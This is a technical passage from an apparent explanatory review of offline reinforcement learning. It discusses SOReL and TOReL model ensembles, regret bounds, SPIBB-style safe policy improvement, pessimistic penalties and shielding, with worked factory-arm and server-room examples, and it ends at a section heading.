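Models gain more weight the higher the probability they gave the recorded outcomes. Nobody can compute the resulting distribution exactly for a large neural network, so SOReL replaces it with an *ensemble*, a small collection of networks. For simulated walking and running, Fellows and colleagues trained ten networks with the same structure but different random starting weights, and kept the eight that best predicted data held back from training. The predictions of networks trained this way tend to be similar where there is plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere.

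The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the ensemble to 90% of the records and measure its errors on the other 10%. Adjust its hyperparameters until the errors are small and about as large as the disagreement between the networks.
2. Train a policy on simulated episodes drawn from all the networks.
3. Repeat the second step with different training settings, and keep the policy with the highest median return in simulation.
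4. Use that median as the prediction and the spread of returns as a warning. If the prediction is too low or the spread too wide, collect more data or improve the models, and start again.

The policy in the second step maximises its average performance over the posterior, $\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[J_\theta(\pi)]$, where $J_\theta(\pi)$ is its performance in the environment that $\theta$ describes. Fellows and colleagues gave the policy a memory by using a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. If half the networks in the posterior predict a tight socket and half a loose one, a policy with memory can push gently, observe how far the part moves, and adjust, whereas a policy that reacts only to the present state has to choose one compromise force.

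Most offline algorithms penalize actions that the data don't cover, but this approach does not. Ni, Derman and colleagues tested the same idea on a wider range of benchmarks in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). Their algorithm, NEUBAY, was competitive with the leading conservative algorithms and set records on seven datasets. It needed simulated episodes of several hundred steps because shorter ones led to overestimates.

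That is surprising because model errors build up over long episodes, but a short simulation relies more on a Q-function's estimate of everything that follows. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate keeps 90% of its weight if the simulation stops after 10 steps, and 5% if it stops after 300. Long simulations therefore reduce the effect of errors in the Q-function but add model error, and NEUBAY includes several design changes to keep the model errors from compounding.

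The prediction also depends on how the networks' estimates are combined. If eight networks predicted that the arm would succeed in 96, 95, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91 and 40% of episodes, the mean would be 87%, the median 93.5%, the minimum 40% and the maximum 96%. Fellows and colleagues compared these summaries and found the median the most stable. A few extreme networks can distort the mean, a single favourable one sets the maximum, and the minimum is often too low.

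The engineer would have to change the calculation slightly for the assembly line. The 2025 version's formula takes the median over individual simulated episodes. The arm's returns are all 0 or 1, so that median would be 1 for any policy that succeeds more than half the time. The engineer should instead average many episodes within each network, then take the median of the eight averages.

### Measuring how wrong the models are

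Fellows and colleagues measure the quality of the ensemble by its *posterior information loss*. It builds on the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero if the two are identical. Write $P^\star(s,a)$ for the true distribution of the reward and next state, and $P_\theta(s,a)$ for a model's version. The loss for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_N^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D_N)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^\star(s,a)\,\|\,P_\theta(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

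Here $\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy would produce in the real environment, with earlier steps weighted more heavily because an error there affects every later prediction.

If the outcomes follow a normal distribution with a known variance $\sigma^2$, the loss splits into two parts. For one predicted quantity, with true mean $f^\star$, model prediction $f_\theta$ and ensemble average $\bar f$,

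$$\mathcal{I}_N^\pi = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(\bar f - f^\star)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(f_\theta - \bar f)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The full version adds up such terms for the reward and every state variable.

Suppose a joint will turn to 10.0° on average, with random variation of 1°, and five models predict 10.1°, 10.2°, 10.3°, 10.4° and 10.5°. Their average is off by 0.3°, so the model error is $0.3^2/2 = 0.045$. The variance of their predictions is 0.02, so the disagreement is $0.02/2 = 0.01$ and the total loss is 0.055. These models are overconfident because their disagreement is much smaller than their error.

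If the ensemble were a faithful sample from the posterior, the true environment would behave like one more member, and the two parts, model error and disagreement, would be equal on average. The first step of SOReL therefore tries to match them. A model error much larger than the disagreement can mean that the networks fit the data badly or that the ensemble understates its uncertainty. Fellows and colleagues treat a prediction as unreliable when the two parts differ by more than a set threshold.

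The check is possible because a log contains next states, which an engineer can compare with the models' predictions. No log contains the true return of a policy that has never run, so it is hard to choose settings for methods that estimate returns directly. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) acknowledges this problem for one such method. The setting has to be selected by an indirect score on held-out trajectories, because the error to be minimised is unavailable.

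On a noisy machine, each next state in the log is the actual outcome of an action, not the average outcome $f^\star$, so the measured error includes random variation that no model could predict. An engineer would have to estimate that variation and subtract it before comparing the error with the disagreement.

### From model error to a limit on regret

The theory behind SOReL limits its *regret*, which here means the difference in performance between the best possible policy and the one SOReL produces. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the largest possible regret is $R_{\max} = (r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. Fellows and colleagues proved that

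$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; 2R_{\max}\,\sup_\pi \sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{I}_N^\pi}{1-\gamma}\right)},$$

where $\sup_\pi$ means that the bound uses the policy with the largest loss.

The proof starts from SOReL's policy being the best one in simulation. It can do worse in reality than the best real-world policy only if its own simulated performance is too high, the other policy's is too low, or both. The regret is therefore at most twice the largest gap between any policy's simulated and real performance. That gap depends on how easily one could tell simulated episodes from real ones, which is limited by the KL divergence between whole episodes. An episode's KL divergence is the sum of those of its steps, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ accounts for this sum.

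With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible regret is 100. The table shows what the theorem gives for different losses. The last column lists the typical prediction error corresponding to each loss, for a model with one predicted quantity and no disagreement.

| Largest information loss | Bound on regret, out of 100 | Typical error, as a share of the random variation |
|---|---|---|
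| 0.01 | 159 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 62 | 4.5% |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 1.4% |
| 0.00001 | 6 | 0.45% |

A bound of 159 is useless because the regret can't exceed 100. A bound of 62 is still weak, since it allows a policy that loses most of the available reward. The requirement is hardest to meet on precise machines. If a joint's random variation is only 0.01°, a loss of 0.001 requires predictions accurate to about 0.0004°.

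The same argument applies to the arm's 20-step episodes, where the return is either 0 or 1. Guaranteeing a success rate within five percentage points of the best possible would require an average loss per step below about 0.00003.

A second theorem describes how the regret falls as data accumulate. For a model with $d$ parameters that can represent the true environment, and for large enough $N$, the expected regret is at most

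$$2R_{\max}\sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{C\,d}{(1-\gamma)N}\right)},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the unknown environment. The bound stays flat at first, drops suddenly once the data outweigh the prior, and then declines slowly. The underlying rate, $d/N$, is the best that any method of estimating such a model can achieve in general, and Fellows and colleagues use this to justify the Bayesian approach to readers who prefer conventional statistics.

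An owner can't work out from the rate how much data is enough. The networks in the experiments have layers of 200 units, and the connections between two such layers alone account for 40,000 parameters. If $C$ were 1 and $\gamma$ were 0.99, the bound would drop below $R_{\max}$ only after about 14 million records. Fellows and colleagues note that the effective $d$ may be much smaller because many parameters are redundant, but that one usually can't work it out in advance.

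The SOReL paper also describes the first theorem as too conservative for most applications, because it protects against the worst environment the policy could meet. SOReL instead bases the decision to deploy on the median return in simulation. An owner would therefore see a forecast, and the theorem doesn't limit its error.

### How good the forecasts were

Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL in five simulated environments: two simple problems (balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a pendulum) and three robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker). They gave SOReL progressively more data, predicted the return at each stage, and then ran the policy in the true environment to check the prediction. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

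The median followed the true return closely, and the true return fell within the predicted range whenever the two parts of the information loss matched. On HalfCheetah, small datasets gave a wide range and a poor match, a correct sign that the policy shouldn't be used. More data fixed both problems. On Hopper, the match was good but the range stayed wide. An owner could have seen these warning signs without running either robot.

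They also compared SOReL with fitted Q-evaluation, which was among the best methods in the DOPE benchmark:

| Robot | Average absolute error, SOReL | Average absolute error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 120 | 470 |
| Hopper | 70 | 550 |

The HalfCheetah figures cover only the dataset sizes at which SOReL's diagnostic gave no warning, which is reasonable because an owner would ignore the other predictions. SOReL's policy earned just under 2,500 per episode on HalfCheetah, so an error of 120 is about 5% of that if the errors in the table are also undiscounted.

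Fitted Q-evaluation works with policies that react only to the current state, so Fellows and colleagues erased the policy's memory at every step and used both methods to evaluate this altered policy. SOReL's models predicted its return better than fitted Q-evaluation did, which is good evidence for the models but less direct evidence about the policy an owner would deploy. The researchers did not compare SOReL with importance sampling, because the datasets contained separate decisions rather than whole trajectories.

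When data were scarce, fitted Q-evaluation often overestimated returns or gave unstable results, while SOReL's errors were usually underestimates. Underestimating might delay a good policy but would not lead anyone to deploy a bad one.

SOReL's forecasts were also useful for choosing its training settings. The correlation between predicted and true returns across settings was 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.70 on Hopper. The resulting HalfCheetah policy did better than the policy that had collected the data, which had a return of about 1,800 per episode.

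Fellows and colleagues took some shortcuts in their experiments. SOReL is supposed to retune everything whenever data arrive, but they kept the ensemble's settings fixed and tuned the policy's training only once per environment, to save computing time. Their simulated episodes also used the real environment's rule for when an episode ends, which is valuable information for a one-legged robot that can fall over. They note that a model could learn this rule from data, but they didn't test how much that would reduce accuracy.

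Fifteen policies at each dataset size, three for each of five environments, are too few to establish how often performance falls outside the predicted range. Even if every range were correct, it would take 59 independent predictions to rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

### Tuning other algorithms without trials

TOReL chooses another algorithm's hyperparameters using simulated runs instead of the usual trial runs in the real environment. It fits an ensemble of models as SOReL does, trains a policy with each combination of hyperparameters, simulates each policy with the ensemble and picks the combination whose policy has the highest median return. Fellows and colleagues don't expect these medians to be close to the real returns, because the other algorithms don't train their policies to cope with uncertainty about the model. Choosing hyperparameters only requires that better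 policies tend to get higher medians.

They tested TOReL on 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset. In 18 of them, the predicted and true returns had a strong, statistically significant positive correlation, meaning a coefficient above 0.5 and a $p$-value below 0.05. The results differed a lot between algorithms:

| Algorithm | Hyperparameter combinations | Strong correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 56 | 7 of 8 datasets |
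| MOReL | 24 | 5 of 6 |
| MOPO | 6 | 4 of 6 |
| IQL | 9 | 2 of 8 |

ReBRAC and IQL learn directly from the recorded decisions, while MOReL and MOPO train inside a learned model. For MOReL on one Walker dataset, predicted and actual performance had a statistically significant correlation of −0.53. Settings with higher predictions therefore tended to perform worse, and an owner with only offline data could not have detected this.

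Fellows and colleagues suggest that the weaker results may come from testing too few hyperparameters, which fits IQL's poor results with nine combinations. In the 2025 version, they also checked the cases without a strong correlation. There, TOReL's choices were only slightly better than an average setting, with an average regret of 0.433 compared with 0.458, where 0 is the best possible result.

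TOReL worked very well with ReBRAC. On six datasets in the 2025 version, the setting it chose was at most 0.04 worse on this scale than the best of the 56. TOReL also did better overall than standard off-policy evaluation. On the ten combinations where Fellows and colleagues could compare them, TOReL had a strong correlation in six, fitted Q-evaluation in four, and importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator in one each. However, fitted Q-evaluation had a higher correlation than TOReL in some of the ten.

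To measure what TOReL saves, they compared it with the bandit of Jackson and colleagues, which tries policies in the real environment one episode at a time. For ReBRAC, the bandit needed this many real steps to match TOReL's choice:

| Task | Real steps needed |
|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 16,000 |
| Hopper | 36,000 |
| Pen, in which a robot hand turns a pen | 7,700 |
| Hammer, in which a robot hand drives a nail | 5,000 |
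| Walker | More than the experiment allowed |

For the arm, 16,000 steps would be 800 episodes under unproven policies.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains a controller to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, uses a simpler way to choose hyperparameters offline. It picks the policy whose own Q-function gives the highest average value at the end of training. This takes almost no extra work, but if the Q-function overestimates an untried action, the same error distorts both the training and the selection.

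*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) uses one set of hyperparameters for each family of tasks, on the grounds that tuning them separately for each dataset gives results that are too optimistic for real use. A company with many similar machines could do the same, but a factory with one unusual assembly line has no related tasks to take settings from.

*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) also runs agents in a learned model, which looks up similar situations in the log. It chooses settings for an agent that will keep learning in the real environment, so it aims for an agent that learns well rather than one that performs well on its first run.

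TOReL's results with ReBRAC suggest that an ensemble can be good enough to rank policies without being good enough to train them. Training searches a vast space of policies and will find and exploit errors in a model, but those errors have much less influence on a choice among 56 finished policies. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that offline tuning can work well in general. They argue that one should train with any evaluator that ranks policies more accurately than the training signal does. The TOReL results suggest that this argument is too strong.

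SOReL does have a weakness here, because it trains and evaluates its policy with the same ensemble. If several networks wrongly predict that an odd grip works, the policy will learn that grip and the forecast will count it as a success. Choosing the training run with the highest median can add to this bias. Training across several networks helps, because a policy gains little from an error that only one of them makes. An engineer could also fit a second ensemble to separate records and use it only for the forecast.

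### Is a first run under SOReL safe?

Fellows and colleagues describe SOReL as safe and, in the 2025 version, as having "reliable performance guarantees once deployed". But its forecast is the median of the simulated returns, so half of them fall below it, and it is not a lower confidence bound. In the example with eight networks, an owner who requires a 90% success rate would approve the candidate because the median is 93.5%, even though one network predicts that the candidate will fail most of the time.

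The lowest prediction would be a more cautious choice, but with eight networks it is not a 95% bound either. If the ensemble represented the uncertainty correctly, the real factory would be like a ninth draw from the same distribution, and each of the nine would be equally likely to be the worst. The true performance would then be below all eight predictions one time in nine, or 11% of the time. Under the same assumption, reducing this to 5% would take 19 networks.

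Fellows and colleagues respond to the demand for a $\delta$ by arguing that a conventional guarantee is about many hypothetical datasets, whereas a posterior uses only the one the owner actually observed. Their own theorems are conventional in this sense, depend on unknown constants, and can't be used to calculate the regret of a particular policy. This is a fair criticism of those theorems, but the importance sampling bound has no unknown constants and holds for any fixed number of episodes. That bound can be far too low to be useful, so the owner has to choose between a strict bound that may not let them approve any policy and a forecast with an unknown error rate.

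Coverage is a more practical problem. The theorem requires the loss for every policy, including policies that take the arm where it has never been, but an engineer can measure model error only on recorded decisions. If the log contains only 5-newton pushes, the networks may score excellently by predicting those pushes almost perfectly, but that score would be no evidence of how well they predict an 8-newton push. The networks might disagree about the harder push and so widen the predicted range, but this is not guaranteed.

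Fellows and colleagues designed their main experiments to avoid this problem. For the three robots, they collected data throughout another agent's training, making sure it included enough bad, moderate and good performance. They say SOReL needs such diverse data when it has no informative prior. A factory could produce a similar log only by letting a beginner run the line and break parts. Fellows and colleagues suggest instead putting existing knowledge into the prior, such as the force at which a housing cracks, but they didn't test this. TOReL did work with ReBRAC on several narrower datasets, though it only had to rank the policies there.

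The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, because they have the same structure and learn from the same records. In the example of the creaking parts, they would all learn that normal pushes succeed 95% of the time, because the log contains no normal pushes on cracked parts. The held-out records would match this rate, the model error and the disagreement would both be small, and SOReL would predict a 95% success rate for a policy whose true rate is 86.5%.

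The main theorems assume that some setting of the model's parameters describes the environment exactly, which Fellows and colleagues call their strictest assumption. They also prove a version without it. If even the best setting has an information loss of $\epsilon$, then with unlimited data the bound on regret still contains the term

$$2R_{\max}\sqrt{1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{C\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right)}.$$

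With $C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is again 62 out of 100, no matter how long the factory collects records. A further term covers policies that are not the best in simulation. The theorem correctly accounts for errors in the model, but an engineer can't measure $\epsilon$ for actions that nobody has tried.

SOReL's forecast can still help find a candidate. The factory could train SOReL on 20,000 of its 100,000 episodes, use the forecast to pick one policy, and then apply the importance sampling test once to the other 80,000. Errors in the ensemble might then lead to a poor candidate, but they couldn't raise the chance of approving it above $\delta$. The test works for a policy with memory if the log contains everything the policy remembers. The test would still need a baseline that sometimes chose the candidate's actions, with known probabilities. If the baseline never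 varied its commands, the forecast might justify a supervised trial of a few episodes, but not giving the policy control of the line.

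## Can a new policy be kept from doing worse than the old one?

SOReL and the importance sampling bound both address how well a candidate will perform. *Safe policy improvement* has an easier target. The owner already accepts the baseline, so training only has to avoid producing something worse. For a permitted loss $\zeta$ and an error probability $\delta$, the new policy $\pi$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big[\,J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

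Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, looked for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline across all environments compatible with the data. The baseline is one of the choices, and its improvement over itself is zero, so the worst-case improvement of the chosen policy can't be negative. Finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, gave up the exact optimum to get a fast method, SPIBB. "Bootstrapping" has yet another meaning here, falling back on the baseline.

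### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

SPIBB is designed for environments with a finite list of states and actions. It has five steps:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state in the log.
2. Use the counts to estimate the probability of each next state and the average reward. This gives a model of the environment.
3. Mark a state and action as rare if the log contains fewer than $N_\wedge$ records of them together. The designer chooses this threshold.
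4. Make the new policy take each rare action exactly as often as the baseline does.
5. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat until it stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with a state that has four actions:

| Action | Estimated value | Rare? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed version |
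|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 2 | No | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 3 | No | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| D | 4 | Yes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Action D looks best, but that estimate comes from few records, so SPIBB doesn't take it more often than the baseline policy does. The relaxed version may take actions with few records less often than the baseline, but never more often. It did better in most of the experiments, although it has no safety proof.

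SPIBB can't improve a deterministic baseline, however long the log. The baseline never takes any alternative to its usual command, so SPIBB counts every alternative as rare and keeps its probability at the baseline's value of zero, which makes the new policy identical to the old one.

### The guaranteed loss

Write $|S|$ and $|A|$ for the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ for the largest possible size of a return, and $\hat J$ for performance in the estimated model. Laroche and colleagues proved that SPIBB's policy satisfies the condition above with

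$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\big).$$

The square root is an upper bound on the error in the estimated transition probabilities of any action with at least $N_\wedge$ records. The factor $2^{|S|}$ appears because the bound has to cover every possible set of next states. An error in these probabilities can shift a policy's estimated performance by at most $2V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times its size. The 2 doubles to 4 because the new policy may be overestimated while the baseline is underestimated. The bracket at the end is the improvement the model predicts. If it is larger than the error term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

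The bound holds even when some actions are rare in the log, because the proof treats a well-recorded action and any copied actions that follow it as one long move. The baseline made the same long moves, so the log records where they lead. This step requires that the baseline collected the data. The bound also covers every policy SPIBB could choose, so training can use the whole log, whereas high-confidence policy improvement has to reserve most of it for the approval test.

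For a small example, take a server room with three temperature states and two fan speeds. Each five-minute step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the highest possible return is 10. About a year of operation gives a log of 100,000 decisions:

| State | Records with slow fan | Records with fast fan |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | 27,000 | 3,000 |
| Normal | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Hot | 100 | 9,900 |

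With two actions, fixing the probability of one also fixes the other, so the policy can change in a state only if both fan speeds reach the threshold there. With $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem gives:

| Threshold | States where the policy may change | Error term, as a multiple of the highest possible return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Cool, normal, hot | 15.6 |
| 3,000 | Cool, normal | 2.8 |
| 30,000 | Normal | 0.90 |
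| Above 30,000 | None | 0, because the policy is the baseline |

An error term larger than the maximum guarantees nothing. Even an error term of 90% of the maximum allows a policy that used to earn 95% of the maximum to fall to 5%, unless the model predicts a large gain. Reducing the error term to 5% would take 9.7 million records of each fan speed in every state where the policy may change. At one decision every five minutes, collecting those records for one fan speed in one state would take 92 years.

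### Thresholds in theory and in practice

The thresholds in published experiments are far lower. Laroche and colleagues mostly used values between about 5 and 20. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a grid of 25 squares towards a goal, but moved in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. The baseline policy scored 0.4, and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets of each size, trained policies on them with several methods, and measured the average performance in the worst 1% of runs.

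Ordinary offline training, which takes the best policy in the estimated model, beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contained them only once or twice, and one lucky outcome made such an action look like a shortcut. SPIBB's worst runs matched or beat the baseline, with slight exceptions when both the threshold and the dataset were very small.

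The theorem can't explain these good results, because for this grid a threshold of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$ give an error term of about 128, while returns lie between 0 and 1. An error term of 0.1 would require about 33 million records of each action that SPIBB may change. In practice designers tune the threshold, which may again require trial runs.

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, proved a tighter bound without changing the algorithm. Their proof replaces each transition that has many possible outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no outcomes. The proof then requires accurate estimates only of single probabilities, not of a whole distribution at once. As a result, the required number of records grows with the logarithm of the number of states, rather than roughly in proportion to the number of states as in the original bound. Suppose an engineer divided the assembly-line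 arm's situations into 1,000 states with two actions each, and set $\gamma = 0.95$ to represent its 20 steps. For an error term of five percentage points, the original formula requires 3.6 billion records of each action in each state. The tighter one requires about 104 million, which is still far more than the two million decisions in the factory's whole log.

Knowledge about the machine can further reduce the number of records needed. If the gripper slips with the same unknown probability in 100 different positions, 50 records from each position give 5,000 records for estimating that probability. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the counts in this way. They also delete an action in advance if its best possible outcome is worse than what the agent could guarantee by acting differently. This step requires knowing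 which transitions are possible, but it needs no data.

Each technique cut the data needed by a factor of about 100 on some benchmarks and had no effect on others. Pooling also made the worst runs worse, because one unlucky estimate affects every position that shares it. Raising the threshold reduced this problem. In a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, raising it from 200 to 1,000 lowered the guaranteed limit on the loss from 41.36 to 19.09. All the losses Engelen and colleagues observed were within the guaranteed limits, but one of those limits, for a simulated taxi, was about 2,895, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety.

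### Allowing small changes

A hard threshold treats 2,999 records as if they were none. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, give each state an error budget $\epsilon$ instead:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

The weight $e(s,a)$ on changing an action's probability is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of records of action $a$ in state $s$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ in the server room, the policy could choose the fan speed freely at normal temperatures. In the hot state, where the slow fan has only 100 records, the policy could raise the probability of choosing it from 1% to about 15%.

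Nadjahi and colleagues proved that the loss is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which in this example is half the highest possible return. Their proof requires that, in every state of the estimated model, choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the baseline is at least as good as following the baseline throughout. One round of improvement satisfies this condition, but the full algorithm, Soft-SPIBB, repeats the step and can violate it. To cover the full algorithm, they assumed that the next state and action are, on average, less than $1/\gamma$ times as uncertain as the current ones.

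Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general. If a state leads to one of $n$ end states with equal probability, the log's visits to that state are divided among them, so each end state has about $1/n$ as many records and is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as uncertain. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the assumption allows uncertainty to grow by a factor of only 1.05, but two end states already give a factor of 1.41. Scholl and colleagues repaired the algorithm by enforcing the original condition in every round, and proved that the repaired version is safe. The variant that performed best in their experiments has no such proof. They also found that the provably safe algorithms need huge amounts of data before their bounds are useful.

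### Continuous sensors and unknown baselines

Counting breaks down when sensors give continuous readings. A set of precise temperature and pressure readings may never occur twice, so almost every count is 0 or 1. Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, which adds up how similar the recorded states are to the present one. For action $a$ in state $s$ it is

$$\tilde N(s,a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a}\max\big(0,\; 1 - \lVert s - s_i\rVert\big).$$

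A pseudo-count counts a record from an identical state as 1 and a record from a distant state as 0. Pseudo-counts were used with a neural network to land a simulated helicopter, whose state consists of two positions and two velocities. Distance between such states is meaningful, but it would be much less useful for camera images, where a cracked part may differ from a sound one in only a few pixels. The SPIBB theorem doesn't cover pseudo-counts.

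SPIBB also has to know the baseline's action probabilities, which nobody records when people run the machine. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the log as the share of visits to a state in which each action occurred. If rewards have a size of at most $R_{\max}$ and the log contains $n$ episodes, the guaranteed loss grows by

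$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}},$$

and the error probability rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + 2\delta'$. For the server room, with 365 daily episodes and $\delta' = 0.025$, this adds about 42% of the highest possible return. No choice of threshold can reduce it. Simão and colleagues explain that otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy.

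They tested the methods on the helicopter task with 1,000 datasets of each size. The table shows how often the new policy beat the true baseline's average performance. Double-DQN is an ordinary algorithm with no special protection for offline use. RaMDP, which Petrik and colleagues proposed, lowers the reward for rarely recorded actions.

| Method | 3,000 recorded decisions | 10,000 recorded decisions |
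|---|---|---|
| Double-DQN | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 87.6% |
| SPIBB | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, baseline estimated by a neural network | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB, baseline estimated by a neural network | 76.0% | 99.6% |

With the smaller datasets, ordinary training made the helicopter fly worse in 99.9% of runs. SPIBB's results are impressive, but its thresholds were pseudo-counts of only 1 and 3, which the researchers chose by experimenting on the same task. An owner who can't experiment might choose worse ones, although Simão and colleagues found that performance was stable across a wide range of settings.

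An estimated baseline can also miss what the operators knew. In the example of the creaking parts, the worker pushed gently on cracked parts. A policy estimated from the log would push gently on a random 10% of parts, cracked or not, so it could do worse than the worker even if it matched the recorded frequencies exactly.

### Pessimism

Scholl and colleagues divide safe-improvement methods into those that restrict the policy, like SPIBB, and those that reduce the estimated value of uncertain actions. Offline training of the latter kind is called *pessimistic*. Suppose a score $L(\pi)$ never exceeds the true performance of any policy, and training picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest score. Then

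$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi_b) \;=\; J(\pi_b) - \big(J(\pi_b) - L(\pi_b)\big).$$

The new policy can therefore perform worse than the baseline by at most the amount the score underestimates the baseline's performance. That amount should be small, because the baseline produced the data and its usual actions appear there often.

It is hard to find a penalty that makes $L$ a true lower bound without making every new action look bad. RaMDP subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from each reward. Laroche and colleagues calculated that the theory required $\kappa$ to be about 100 on their grid, but 0.003 worked best. At 0.004 the agent avoided the goal because the squares near it had few records, and at 0.002 RaMDP behaved much like ordinary training. Even at 0.003, some runs on small datasets were disastrous, though the average was good.

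CQL, the algorithm that let the air get too hot in the cooling testbed of Zhan and colleagues, uses a penalty that doesn't require counting. While it trains the Q-function, it adds the term

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

to the error it minimises. Here $D$ is the dataset and $\mu$ is a distribution of actions, which may be the policy in training. The term pushes down the values of actions that the policy might choose and pushes up those of recorded actions, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DOMAIN*, apply a similar penalty to decisions simulated in a learned model, and make it heavier where the model is less accurate. They prove that the resulting values are lower bounds outside the region the data cover, and that the method has a safe-improvement guarantee. On D4RL, a standard set of offline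 tasks, average performance rose by 1.8% over earlier methods.

Steier sets out what the general guarantees for pessimistic methods assume. With $d$ features and episodes of $H$ steps, the methods need an amount of data that is a polynomial in $d$, $H$ and a coverage coefficient $C_\star$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$, to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The coefficient measures how well the data cover the states the target policy would visit, so the log doesn't have to cover every policy. If the target policy visits states missing from the log, $C_\star$ is infinite, and no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

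In the linear case, rewards and transitions must also be linear in features known in advance. This is a stronger condition than assuming linear Q-functions, as the impossibility result of Wang, Foster and Kakade does. Steier warns that features taken from an arbitrary deep network violate this condition and can create false confidence. For more flexible models, current results again require completeness. When a log has poor coverage, Steier advises estimating an interval for the policy's performance and waiting for more data before deploying the policy.

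### When the old policy is a poor standard

How useful it is to guarantee that a new policy will do no worse than the old one, the baseline, depends on how good the baseline is. Laroche and colleagues varied the baseline's quality in randomly generated environments with 50 states. When it was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe, judged by the worst 1% of runs. When it was barely better than random, almost any change was an improvement. Ordinary training and RaMDP then did best, both on average and in their worst runs, while SPIBB kept following the bad policy for too long when data were scarce.

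This kind of guarantee is of little use to an owner who needs a 90% success rate if the baseline has dropped to 80% since the factory changed its parts supplier. Even with $\zeta = 0$, SPIBB would guarantee only 80%. The owner would need either a guaranteed improvement of ten percentage points or a bound on the candidate's own performance.

SPIBB can also preserve the baseline's dangerous behaviour. In the server room, the hot state has the fewest records, so as the threshold rises, SPIBB copies the old controller there first. If that controller sometimes slows the fans when the room is hot, the new policy will too. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) criticise SPIBB for assuming that the baseline is safe. They combine SPIBB with a shield, computed from the same data, that rules out actions too likely to end in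 an unsafe state. In most of their experiments, this improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

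## What do simulators and a few real trials add?

The methods so far keep the candidate off the assembly line until someone has approved it. Running it there a few times can provide more information than the whole log. For the candidate that differed most from the baseline, 100,000 recorded episodes were about as informative as five episodes run with the candidate itself, which a fast arm could complete in a few minutes. Trials also don't require importance weights or a model of the factory.

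### Counting failures

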